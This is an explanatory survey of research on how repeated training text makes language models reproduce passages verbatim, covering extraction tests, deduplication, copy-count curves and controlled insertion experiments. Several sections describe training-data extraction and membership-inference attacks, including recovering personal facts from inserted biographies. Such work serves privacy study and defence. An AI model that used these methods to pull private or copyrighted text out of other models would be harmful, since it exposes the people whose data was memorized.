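# How repeated training text leads language models to reproduce it, and how this is measured

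## What duplication, memorization and regurgitation mean

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Most of what it generates is new wording, but it sometimes reproduces a passage of its training text word for word, such as a licence notice, a page of a novel or somebody's phone number. Training text contains a lot of repetition, and models reproduce passages that occur in it many times far more often than passages that occur once. *FictionalQA* (2025), which introduces a dataset for studying the effect, calls this the most widely corroborated result in the field.

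Researchers first took up the subject because of privacy. Carlini (2025), in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, gives the example of a hospital that trains a model on patient data and releases it, which lets an attacker query the model for a patient's record. Copyright later became a concern too. In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that OpenAI's GPT models had memorized its articles. Repeated text also makes benchmarks, the test sets developers use to score their models, less reliable, because a model may recall a test item from its training data instead of working it out. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found a 61-word passage that appeared 61,036 times in the training part of C4, a widely used web dataset, and that also appeared 61 times in the validation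 part.

Developers run memorization audits, planned tests of how much training text a model has memorized or will output, and publish the results with their models. But people outside the company usually want to know what the finished product will reproduce when someone deliberately tries to extract training text. Whether the audit results show this depends partly on the meaning of terms such as "memorization", which researchers, lawyers and developers do not all use in the same way.

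### Training, loss and epochs

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At every position in a text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, an algorithm computes a loss from the probability $p$ that the model assigned to the token that actually comes next in the text. The loss is usually $-\ln p$, which is 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss on that text.

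A language model can lower its training loss by learning English grammar or by learning one particular paragraph, and the training objective does not distinguish between the two. Each time a paragraph appears, training adjusts the model's weights slightly to make that paragraph more likely. Later training on other text may partly undo a single adjustment, but a thousand repetitions move the weights in roughly the same direction a thousand times.

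Training text repeats when the dataset contains copies and when developers train for more than one epoch, or complete pass over the data. According to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), developers mostly trained early large models for a single epoch. Later studies estimated that returns start to diminish at about four epochs, and the developers of Microsoft's Phi-4 reported gains from up to 12 epochs on synthetic data. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) estimates that a repeated token falls to half the value of a new one after four or five epochs in ordinary conditions, and after about ten when the training data is very large for the size of the model. Developers have a reason to repeat data because good new text is scarce.

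### From one token to a whole passage

To find the probability that a model will generate a whole passage, multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it. For a suffix of 50 tokens $y_1, \dots, y_{50}$ that follows a prompt $x$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{50} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The probability of a whole suffix is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it can be low even when each token is likely. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 50-token suffix in which every token has probability 0.9. The probability of the whole suffix is about 0.5%. The table shows the same calculation for other values.

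| Probability of each token | Loss per token | Probability of the 50-token suffix | Average number of tries to get it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | about $10^{-15}$ | about $10^{15}$ |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.0014% | 70,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.5% | 194 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 60% | 1.7 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 95% | 1.05 |

When the probability of each token rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the suffix becomes about 117 times as probable. A user who would have seen it reproduced once in a couple of hundred attempts would now see it more often than not. Extra copies of a passage can therefore have a large effect on reproduction even if they raise the probability of each token only slightly. They may also have no visible effect for a long time beforehand. From 0.5 to 0.8, the suffix becomes more than ten billion times as probable but is still so unlikely that almost nobody would see it. Above 0.999, further increases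 make little difference.

The table's values are calculated, and they don't show how many copies move a model from one row to the next. That number depends on the model, the passage and the training run, and only experiments can determine it. In real passages, the probability also varies from token to token. A model will predict the second half of a stock phrase whether or not it was trained on the passage, while its prediction of a surname or a date may be close to a guess. If 49 tokens each have a probability of 0.999 and one has a probability of 0.1, the suffix has a probability of about 9.5%, and nearly all of the shortfall comes from that one token. Much of what a model has to learn from repetition is therefore the few tokens that nobody could predict from general knowledge of the language.

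### Three words for three things

*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay written for lawyers, sets out definitions that much of the later work follows. A model has memorized a piece of training data when someone could, by any means, reconstruct from the model an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that data. Regurgitation is when a model generates such a copy, whether or not the user intended it to. Extraction is the narrower case in which the user did intend it.

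If a user pastes in the opening of a news article to get the rest and the model supplies it, that is both extraction and regurgitation. If another user asks for a summary of the same events and the model reproduces three paragraphs of the article, that is only regurgitation, because the user wasn't trying to get the text. The model had memorized the article in both cases, and this would be true even if neither user had prompted it.

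When a prompt contains only the first few sentences of an article and the model outputs hundreds more words of it, those words must have come from the model's parameters. Some have disputed this. OpenAI answered the *Times* by calling the newspaper's prompts misuse and not typical user activity, which attributes the copying to the prompt. The economist Tyler Cowen argued that a toothpick also contains today's *New York Times*, if you measure it precisely enough and translate the digits into English. His objection applies when the prompt carries the information, as when a user pastes in a paragraph and asks the model to repeat it, which shows nothing about what the model has memorized. Cooper and Grimmelmann place memorization at the back end, where training fixes it, and regurgitation and extraction at the front end, where someone gives a particular prompt to a particular system.

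A deployed system includes more than the model. It may also refuse certain requests or check outputs against a list of protected texts, which keeps users from seeing a memorized passage but doesn't remove it from the model. So a product that never regurgitates may still use a model that has memorized a great deal.

"By any means" is hard to test, so researchers use a more measurable sign. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) defines memorization of a sequence, loosely, as the model giving it unusually high probability compared with similar text from outside the training data. A passage can meet that standard and still be far too improbable to appear in any realistic number of tries. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey, lists several other definitions, two of which bear directly on repetition.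 Under k-eidetic memorization, a string counts as memorized only if someone can extract it and it occurs in no more than k training examples, so the definition depends on the number of copies. Counterfactual memorization is the difference that including a passage in training makes to the model's predictions on it. Measuring it properly requires training models with and without the passage, which takes a lot of computation.

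### The standard test

Most published figures come from a procedure that takes less work, called discoverable extraction. The tester takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 as a prompt, and lets it continue by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The passage counts as extracted only if the next 50 tokens match the original exactly. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, illustrate the definition with a phone number. If the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes the first four words with those digits, the number is extractable with four words of context. They tested continuations of 50 tokens, which averaged about 25 words in their data, and found that more text was extractable with longer prompts.

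Developers use the same method. Google trained its VaultGemma model with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one training record can change the model. The *VaultGemma* report (2025) describes running the test on roughly a million training samples, with 50-token prefixes and suffixes. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives one rate for exact matches and another for approximate ones, meaning continuations within an edit distance of 10%, or about five changed tokens in 50. On average, approximate memorization was about 24 times as common as exact memorization. An audit that reports only exact matches could miss most of the near-copies that a reader would easily recognise.

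A pass or a fail can mislead in other ways. In *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim cases?*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) show a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that the model Llama 1 13B continues correctly until the end, where it puts an ellipsis instead of the book's full stop. The test records a failure, yet the exact passage had a probability of about 14%, so a user who sampled at random from the model would get it about once in seven attempts. The opposite error is also possible. If every correct token had a probability just above one half, greedy decoding would return the whole suffix and the test would record a success, but random sampling would need something like $10^{15}$ tries to produce it. Chatbots commonly sample, so neither a pass nor a fail directly predicts what their users will see.

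A match also doesn't prove memorization by itself. The Stanford AI Lab describes how Pythia 6.9B, an open research model, completed a list of medical abbreviations exactly as it appeared in the training data, where it occurred only once. But a version of the model saved before training reached that list completed it just as well, presumably because any model that has learned the abbreviations elsewhere can predict their expansions. Researchers usually guard against this by requiring a long match, since general competence is much less likely to produce 50 matching tokens than ten. Newer tests also calibrate against comparable text from outside the training data.

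The procedure also requires the tester to have the training text and be able to query the base model, which is the model before developers train it to converse and refuse requests. Someone testing a chatbot may lack both the text and that access.

### What counts as a copy

Any claim that a passage occurred 100 times depends on a rule for what counts as the same passage. Lee and colleagues found a sentence in a news dataset that begins "I left for California in 1979", once with a comma after the year and once without. In a hypothetical training set, three documents contain the version without the comma, five contain the version with it, and twelve others contain only a seven-word run from the end of the sentence. The developer trains on this set for four epochs.

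| Rule | Count for the version without the comma |
|---|---|
| Identical sentence | 3 |
| Identical run of at least 50 tokens | 0, because the sentence is too short |
| Near-duplicate sentence | 8 |
| Any shared run of five words | 20 |
| Identical sentence, counted once per epoch | 12 |

The 50-token rule can miss duplicates in short documents. Lee and colleagues applied it to that news dataset, where 90% of the documents are shorter than 50 tokens, and it marked only 0.76% of the training tokens as duplicated. Their other method, which compares whole documents and allows small differences, marked 4.86% of the documents. Rules for benchmark contamination also vary. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) notes that OpenAI looked for shared strings of 50 characters with GPT-4, while Meta looked for shared runs of eight tokens with Llama 3.

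Experiments can show which count best predicts memorization. For *The mosaic memory of large language models* (2026), Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye planted artificial 100-token passages, known as canaries, in the training data of four small models, along with altered versions. They then calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect as the altered ones. A version with a tenth of its tokens replaced had 0.60 to 0.65 of the effect of an exact copy, and one with half replaced had 0.13 to 0.19. In one of the models, a canary cut into 20-token pieces and scattered through the data had about 0.48 of the effect of an intact copy. If a short sentence behaves like a 100-token canary, which the experiment did not test, the five sentences with a comma would add the equivalent of at least three exact copies to the three already there.

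Real datasets hold many such variants. In SlimPajama, a web dataset with duplicate documents already removed, Shilov and colleagues found that a sequence with 1,000 exact copies had on average 3,000 more versions that differed by at most ten edits. Their earlier paper, *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), found that a tenth of the duplicated sequences in The Pile, the dataset behind many of the best-known memorization figures, had as many near-copies as exact ones. A low count of exact copies is therefore weak evidence that a passage was rare. Carlini likewise notes that a sequence listed as occurring once in the 2022 study may have had a million nearly identical copies that the study didn't count.

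Training for several epochs multiplies every passage's exposures by the same factor but leaves the duplicate count unchanged. Three copies seen in each of four epochs may not have the same effect as twelve copies seen in a single epoch, although both give twelve exposures. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* reports that, at identical counts, loss is lower when the repeats are spaced across epochs and spread over many samples. That result concerns how well a model predicts text in general and does not establish whether spacing changes verbatim recall in the same way.

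## Copy counts and recall in models already trained

In 2022 two groups of researchers measured how recall varies with the number of copies in models that other people had already trained. The method needs a model whose training data is public. Researchers count how often a passage occurs in that data, check whether the model outputs it, and compare passages with different counts. This takes much less computation than training new models, so researchers can test hundreds of thousands of passages. However, nobody assigned the copy counts at random, so passages with different counts can also differ in other ways, as a licence notice with 800 copies does from a diary entry with one.

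### Completing a passage from its opening

Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, a family of four open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on The Pile. Heavily repeated passages are so rare in the data that a random sample of 50,000 would have contained too few to study. The researchers therefore grouped passages with 2 to about 900 exact copies into narrow ranges, such as 6 to 8 copies or 724 to 861, and drew 1,000 passages from each range. They did this for passage lengths up to 500 tokens, which gave them roughly 500,000 passages. They then ran the greedy test described earlier, prompting with all but the last 50 tokens of each passage.

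The share of passages that a model completed exactly rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the copy count $d$:

$$\text{share completed} \approx a + b \log_{10} d$$

In a log-linear relation like this, going from 5 copies to 50 adds as many percentage points as going from 50 to 500. The models did complete some passages that had only a few copies in the training data, but rarely.

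The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. An audit that uses 50-token prompts can therefore miss a lot of text that someone with a full page of the original could extract.

Larger models memorized two to five times as much as smaller ones in the same family, and a tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of passages memorized by about 19 percentage points. This trend fit the data almost perfectly, but the data came from only four models. The evidence on size is in one respect better than the evidence on copy counts, because models of different sizes had to complete the same passages from the same training data.

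These percentages come from a sample chosen to contain far more repeated text than The Pile does. When Carlini and colleagues drew 1,000-token passages at random, the largest model completed 7% of them and the smallest 4%. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model trained on different web data, completed 2%. From these tests they estimated that at least 1% of The Pile was extractable from the largest model but not from GPT-2 XL.

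The pattern was less tidy in other model families:

- **T5.** Google trained these models to fill gaps in a text instead of continuing it. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters filled every gap in only 3.5% of passages with 100 copies, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 53.6% of such passages. More copies did not always mean more recall, either. T5 did better on passages with 138 to 158 copies than on those with 159 to 196, because many passages in the lower range consisted mainly of blank space.
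- **OPT.** Meta trained these models on a deduplicated dataset that partly overlapped with The Pile. Recall still rose with model size, but even the 66-billion-parameter model memorized a smaller fraction of The Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model. Careful data cleaning may explain this, or OPT may simply have seen somewhat different text. The researchers could not tell which, because they did not have OPT's training data.

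Later work on code also found more recall in larger models, but recall rose less with size than it did in GPT-Neo. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) recovered 45.5% of its test set from the 15-billion-parameter version of StarCoder2 and 38.9% from the 3-billion version, a difference of 6.6 points. At GPT-Neo's rate, a fivefold increase in size would have added about 13 points.

### Generating text without a prompt

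An attacker may not have the opening of the text they want. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, studied an attack for this situation, in which someone generates a large amount of text without a prompt and then looks for passages that seem to be copied. To see which passages came out, they matched the output against the training data:

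1. They counted how many times each 100-character sequence occurred in the training data, treating only identical sequences as copies.
2. They generated text from the model without a prompt and searched it for those same sequences.
3. For each copy count, they calculated how often a training sequence with that count appeared in the output on average.
4. They scaled the result to an amount of generated text as large as the training set.

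After the scaling in step 4, a model with perfect memorization, drawing its output at random from the training data, would generate a sequence with $d$ copies about $d$ times. The real models, which had between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters, generated training sequences far less often than that, especially those with few copies. But the rate at which they generated a sequence rose much faster than its copy count, a relation Kandpal and colleagues call superlinear. On average, a sequence with ten copies appeared about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. If the rate is proportional to $d^k$, then $k$ is about 3 over that range, compared with 1 for perfect memorization.

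Models reproduced more training text when the researchers sampled only from the few most probable tokens at each step, or lowered the temperature, which shifts probability towards tokens that are already likely. Under every sampling setting, sequences with few copies in the training data rarely appeared in the output. A developer can change these settings without retraining, so two products built on the same model may reproduce training text at different rates.

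### Why "log-linear" and "superlinear" do not conflict

Carlini and colleagues measured the share of passages that a model can complete when given the opening, and this share cannot exceed 100%. Kandpal and colleagues measured how often a model generates a passage without a prompt, which can vary by many orders of magnitude. The numbers in this table are invented, but they follow both patterns.

| Copies in the training data | Share of passages completed from their opening | Average unprompted appearances per passage, in output as large as the training set | The same under perfect memorization |
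|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.00001 | 1 |
| 10 | 25% | 0.01 | 10 |
| 100 | 45% | 10 | 100 |

Each tenfold increase in copies adds 20 percentage points to the share completed and multiplies the unprompted appearances by 1,000.

To output a passage without a prompt, a model has to generate both the opening and the continuation, so the probability of the passage is the product of the two probabilities. Suppose that extra copies make the opening ten times as likely and the continuation 117 times as likely, as in the earlier example where the probability of each of 50 tokens rose from 0.9 to 0.99. The whole passage would then be more than 1,000 times as likely, but the result of the greedy test would be the same.

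### The same models with and without duplicates

Kandpal and colleagues also compared two models trained by Lee and colleagues. One, with 1.5 billion parameters, was trained on C4, and the other on a version of C4 from which repeated runs of at least 50 tokens had been removed. Kandpal and colleagues generated a million samples of 256 tokens from each model and counted the distinct 400-character training sequences in the output. They used 400 characters here to avoid counting passages too short for the deduplication to have removed.

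| Measure | Trained on C4 | Trained on deduplicated C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct training sequences generated | 1,427,212 | 68,090 |
| Share of all training sequences, as reported | 0.14% | 0.007% |
| Detection score using compressed length | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Detection score using lowercased text | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Detection score using a second model | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Deduplication reduced the copied output by a factor of about 21. The detection scores measure membership inference, the second half of the attack, in which the attacker tries to identify which generated passages came from the training data. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Two of the three methods became much less accurate after deduplication. The third, which compares the model's predictions with those of a second language model, worked almost as well as before, so an attacker could still recognise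 many of the training passages that the model reproduced.

Carlini and colleagues found that deduplication helped much less when they prompted the same two models with the openings of passages from the original C4. For passages that had occurred fewer than 35 times, it cut the share completed from 3.6% to 1.2%, a factor of three. For passages with more than about 100 copies, it did not help, probably because near-duplicates had survived. The two tests used different samples, so the factors of 21 and three are not strictly comparable. Still, a developer who reported only the unprompted result would understate the risk from someone who already has part of the text.

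### Is it the copies that cause the recall?

The comparison of the two C4 models is good evidence that repetition causes some of the copying, because the researchers changed the data and the copying fell. It does not show how much each extra copy adds. The curves do not reliably show this either, because they are based on different passages at each copy count, and passages with many copies tend to be unusual in other ways.

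Passages that are copied often may also be easy to predict. Carlini and colleagues found that all four GPT-Neo models could complete open-source licences, website cookie notices and standard pieces of code. To see how much of this was general competence, they gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had not trained on The Pile. It completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of its successes were number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. So predictability alone explains only a small part of the recall. But the comparison doesn't show whether simple text needs fewer copies to be memorized. If it does, and if simple text also gets copied more, the curve of recall against copy count will exaggerate the effect of copies.

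Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, tried to separate these factors in the Pythia models, which trained on a deduplicated version of The Pile. They sorted the passages that Pythia could complete into three groups:

- **Recitation:** passages with at least six copies.
- **Reconstruction:** passages that follow a repeating or counting pattern, which a model could continue without having seen them.
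- **Recollection:** everything else.

Recitation accounted for most memorized passages in every model. Recollection grew from 4.5% of memorized passages in the smallest model to 11.3% in the largest, which suggests that larger models need fewer copies to memorize a passage. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) uses the same five-copy boundary to sort Pythia's memorized text.

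Prashanth and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to predict which passages Pythia would memorize. Among passages with more than five copies, the exact number hardly mattered, whereas in GPT-Neo memorization rose steadily up to 900 copies. The Pythia result is weak evidence that further copies don't increase memorization, because the statistical model also included perplexity, a measure of how badly Pythia predicts a passage. Extra copies presumably cause memorization by making a passage easier for Pythia to predict, so holding perplexity constant removes much of their effect.

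Another difficulty is that these counts leave out near-duplicates. Shilov and colleagues reconstructed the GPT-Neo sample for passages with 32 to 1,024 copies, using a version of The Pile without its copyrighted parts. Almost 30% of the passages had at least one other version in which no more than four of the 100 tokens differed. The researchers argue that, because of such near-duplicates, studies of this kind may overestimate the effect of exact copies. Their search would have missed many near-duplicates because it covered only versions of the same length that themselves occurred at least twice.

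Fame causes a similar problem. People quote a famous novel in reviews, essays and lists of favourite lines, so the model sees parts of it far more often than a count of complete passages suggests. The count is then too low, but this is not evidence against repetition as the cause of recall, because the quotations are repetitions too. Predictable text is a more serious challenge to that explanation, since a model may be able to produce it without having seen a copy. Few studies have examined these questions for complete works. *Memorization* (2025), which studies the reconstruction of whole books, notes that earlier extraction research had not examined how duplication affects such reconstruction.

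Another result from Kandpal and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much these differences matter. When they trained their smallest model for twice as many epochs, it generated training sequences about three times as often, whatever their copy count. This comparison holds the text constant, because extra epochs repeat every passage. If extra copies worked like extra epochs, a passage with ten copies would be generated about 38 times as often as a passage with one, instead of 1,000 times. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences between the passages, including uncounted near-duplicates. But a second pass late in training may also have less effect than a second copy seen earlier, so 38 is not a corrected estimate of the effect of ten copies.

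### Passages that seem to occur only once

For privacy, the left end of the curve matters most, because somebody's medical history may occur in the data only once. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) examined these cases in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They tested a million passages from Pythia's training data on the 6.9-billion-parameter model and found about 9,000 that it had apparently memorized, meaning that a prompt of at most 32 tokens produced the next 32. They estimated how common 2,500 of these were by searching for a 16-token excerpt from each in about a tenth of the dataset. By their estimate, 94% of the 2,500 occurred at least once in every five million training examples, or roughly 20 times in the whole dataset.

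They inspected the remaining 6% by hand, and every passage fell into one of four types:

| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | Code in which the prompt already contains the name that varies |
| Variation | 21% | A psalm with unusual verse numbering |
| Induction | 17% | A table of numbers that increase by one |
| Composition | 8% | A list of medical abbreviations and their meanings |

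The psalm was miscounted, because the same words occur elsewhere in the data with different formatting. In most of the other cases, the model could work out the continuation from the prompt and from patterns it had learned in other text. As with the medical abbreviations described earlier, the model could produce some of these passages without having trained on them. Huang and colleagues conclude that memorization after a single occurrence is probably an illusion. If so, the true curve starts lower than the published ones and rises more steeply over the first few copies.

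This study used a sample of ordinary text and one fairly small model, so it can't rule out that a larger model would memorize an unusual passage after seeing it once. Researchers can test that directly by inserting a new passage into the training data exactly once.

### Results from newer open models

Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, repeated both kinds of measurement on three newer base models with public training data. Comma has 7 billion parameters and was trained on Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed English text. DFM Decoder is a version of Comma trained further, mainly on the Danish dataset Dynaword. OLMo 3 has 32 billion parameters and was trained on Dolma 3, a very large dataset taken mostly from the web.

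The researchers gave each model the first 50 tokens of 1,000 random training documents and sampled ten continuations of each. The table shows how often the next 50 tokens matched the original document, with the number of documents in brackets.

| Model and dataset | 1 copy | 2 to 9 copies | 10 or more copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, Common Pile | 0.9% (938) | 1.1% (36) | 48.5% (26) |
| DFM Decoder, Common Pile | 0.8% (938) | 0.6% (36) | 45.0% (26) |
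| DFM Decoder, Dynaword | 0.6% (941) | 4.4% (57) | 100% (2) |
| OLMo 3, Dolma 3 | 0.2% (86) | 0.9% (703) | 2.8% (211) |

In every row, recall is highest for the documents with the most copies, but some groups are very small, and the 100% figure comes from only two documents. OLMo 3 is more than four times as large as Comma, yet it reproduced documents with ten or more copies far less often. Part of the reason may be that "10 or more" includes both a page with a dozen copies and a licence with many thousands. A recall rate measured at a given copy count in one model is a poor guide to recall in another model trained on different data.

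Of Comma's unprompted outputs, 17.7% contained a run of at least 50 tokens from the training data, compared with 41.4% of OLMo 3's. Much of this was licences, code and other standard text. The results for Comma also fit the superlinear pattern. Only 2.6% of the sampled Common Pile documents began with text that had ten or more copies, but 58% of the long copied runs did. Text that occurred once made up 94% of the sampled openings and only 18% of the copied runs. The comparison is rough because copied runs can come from any part of a document. Text that occurred once can still account for a noticeable part of the copied output because there is so much of it, although some of it will have had near-duplicates.

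When Barmina and colleagues prompted the models with the opening of a document, only 1.0% to 2.2% of the outputs matched that document's next 50 tokens. But between 9.0% and 13.6% contained a run of at least 50 tokens from somewhere in the training data, usually from a different document. Carlini and colleagues had found a proportionally smaller gap in GPT-Neo. For passages with 100 copies, 15.8% of outputs matched the expected continuation and 32.6% matched text somewhere in The Pile. The standard audit compares each output only with the document that supplied the prompt, so it counts copying from other documents as failed extraction.

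## Pretraining experiments that insert text a chosen number of times

In an existing dataset, passages with many copies also tend to be easier to predict than rare ones, which makes the effect of the copies hard to isolate. Researchers who train their own models can avoid this problem by collecting passages that the training data does not contain, assigning each a random number of copies, and inserting those copies before training. Random assignment makes the groups equally predictable and equally famous on average, so if the model recalls passages with 256 copies better than passages with one, the extra copies must be the cause. The researchers also leave some passages out of training to measure how much the model can produce from general competence.

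Random groups can still differ by chance. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) used a model trained only on web text to score how predictable each book excerpt was. It then balanced those scores across 12 groups of 2,810 excerpts, which were inserted between 1 and 128 times.

### The Hubble models

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained eight main models, one for each combination of size (1 billion or 8 billion parameters), amount of web text (100 billion or 500 billion tokens), and training with or without inserted text. They inserted biographies, chat logs, benchmark questions, 1,000-character passages from books and Wikipedia, and one randomly chosen sentence from each of many pairs of paraphrases. They held back the other sentence of each pair to test which version the model preferred. Most types of item appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.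 The copies together made up 0.08% of the smaller training set, and the models trained with insertions did as well on general benchmarks as those trained without them.

An assigned copy count is correct only if the rest of the training data contains no other copies. Wei and colleagues therefore searched the web text for overlaps with the longer items and removed 7,540 documents. They dropped short items, such as benchmark questions, that already occurred in the web text.

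This failed for ELLie, a test of whether models understand sentences with missing words. Many ELLie questions share their first sentence, so a question that was never inserted could be nearly identical to one inserted 16 times. Models trained with the insertions correctly answered more than half of the questions that had not been inserted, while the standard models scored close to zero. Wei and colleagues concluded that they could not use ELLie to study the effect of copy counts.

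### The number of copies needed depends on the test

The number of copies needed to memorize a text depends on the test used, even for the same models. The table shows the lowest copy count at which each test detected an effect in models trained on 100 billion tokens.

| Test | Lowest copy count with an effect |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the benchmarks PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA | 1 |
| Loss on Wikipedia passages (8B model) | 4 |
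| Exact continuation of Wikipedia passages (8B model) | 16 |

Wei and colleagues tested exact recall by giving the model the first 50 tokens of a passage and checking whether it produced the next 100. They did not test any insertion counts between 4 and 16, so exact recall may begin anywhere in that range. Researchers can detect memorization at lower counts by measuring loss, because they can average it over many passages and pick up a small shift. A small rise in the probability of each token can still leave the exact 100-token continuation very unlikely.

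An audit of this model could therefore accurately report either that it had memorized the four-copy passages or that it had not. The exact test is closer to what a user would see, but its results do not always replicate. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* reports rerunning a 32-token version on passages that an earlier study had listed as memorized by Pythia. Between 10% and 20% of the passages failed, probably because of small numerical differences between the two computing set-ups.

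The model needed fewer copies to learn personal facts than to reproduce whole passages. Many of the inserted biographies described fictional people, with details such as a birthplace, university, email address and identification number. In the easiest attack, the attacker knew the whole biography except for one fact, and the model had to pick that fact from 10 candidates, or 15 for email addresses. For biographies inserted 16 times, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens picked correctly nearly 100% of the time. With 16 copies of a Wikipedia passage, the same model was only beginning to reproduce the text exactly. An audit based on long exact matches could therefore miss personal information that an attacker could already extract.

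Few real attackers know that much, and accuracy fell a lot when the attacker had only a name. The results also varied by type of fact. The models could often generate an email address from little information. They could generate an identification number when given the preceding text of the biography, but not from a name alone. Wei and colleagues stress that their tests give lower bounds, because a better prompt might recover more.

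They also trained models on biographies in which every copy had different wording, so a count of exact duplicates would have found none of this repetition. The success rate of the easiest attack on the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 100% to 89%. But for heavily repeated biographies, attacks that used only the name worked better than after training on exact copies.

### More training data weakens the effect of each copy

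Both sets of web text received the same insertions, so a passage with 16 copies appeared about once every 6 billion tokens in the smaller set and once every 31 billion in the larger. On nearly every test, additional copies increased memorization less in the models trained on the larger set. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and conclude that memorization depends on how often a passage occurs relative to the size of the training data. The direction of the effect is clear, but two dataset sizes are too few to show that five times as much data exactly cancels out five times as many copies.

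The timing of the copies also mattered. The researchers trained six more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, inserting the copies during only one half or one quarter of training. The model that received all the copies in the first quarter showed no memorization on their tests at the end of training, while the one that received them in the last quarter memorized more than a model that had received the same copies throughout training.

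In versions of the models saved during training, the probability given to passages with 256 copies rose while copies were arriving, peaked when they stopped, and then declined as the models forgot the text. Squeezing the copies into one quarter also put them closer together, which may have helped the last-quarter model. The spacing was the same in the first and last quarters, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

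### How memory builds and fades between copies

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* offers an explanation for this pattern. The researchers took the change in loss on a passage $x$ at a single training step and split it into separate contributions:

$$\Delta \ell(x) = -\sum_{\rho} \lVert \Phi(x) \rVert \, \lVert u^{\rho} \rVert \cos\big(\Phi(x), u^{\rho}\big)$$

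Each $\rho$ is one source of that step's adjustment to the parameters. It can be a passage in that step's batch of training text, momentum left over from earlier steps, or weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. The size of $u^{\rho}$ is how far that source moves the parameters, and the size of $\Phi(x)$ is how sensitive the loss on $x$ is to such movements. A source with a positive cosine, or alignment, lowers the loss on $x$, one with a negative cosine raises it, and one with a cosine of zero leaves it unchanged.

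The researchers applied this to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In the 1-billion-parameter model, they measured how closely a passage's own training update aligned with reducing the loss on that passage. The alignment was 0.3 to 0.4 for memorized passages with more than five copies and about 0.18 for passages the model had not memorized. Each copy of a memorized passage therefore did more to strengthen the model's memory of it.

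But for most of training, updates from other text had a negative alignment with these heavily copied passages, and weight decay also weakened the model's memory of them. The model kept losing part of that memory, and further copies restored it. For memorized passages with five copies or fewer, the alignment was around zero, so the model could keep them without much repetition.

The study used only 32 passages per group. It also simulated the updates at saved checkpoints and left out momentum, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the differences between groups.

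A simplified calculation shows how forgetting could produce dilution. Suppose that each copy adds one unit of memory and that a share $r$ of the total survives until the next copy. After many copies, the memory levels off at $1/(1-r)$, which is 10 units if $r$ is 0.9. If the same copies are five times as far apart, the surviving share is $0.9^5$, or about 0.59, and the memory levels off at about 2.4 units. These values are invented, and the calculation assumes a constant rate of forgetting. But it explains why the frequency of a passage could matter more than its total number of copies, and why little memory remains of a passage whose copies stop early in training.

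Wei and colleagues suggest that developers put sensitive text early in training so that the model forgets it. This may work less well in large models. Their timing experiments used only 1-billion-parameter models, and the Pythia analysis found that forgetting became weaker as models grew. A finished model can also still assign such text a higher probability because it was trained on it, without the tests having detected this.

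### Larger models need fewer copies

At every copy count, the 8-billion-parameter Hubble model memorized more than the 1-billion-parameter one. A membership inference test measured how well each model's loss separated inserted passages from passages that were never inserted, with 0.5 equal to guessing. After training on 500 billion tokens, the smaller model scored 0.73 on book passages inserted 64 times, and the larger model reached the same score at 16 copies. On biographies, the smaller model scored 0.93 at 64 copies and the larger one 0.90 at 16. By this measure, the model eight times as large needed roughly a quarter as many copies to reach a similar score.

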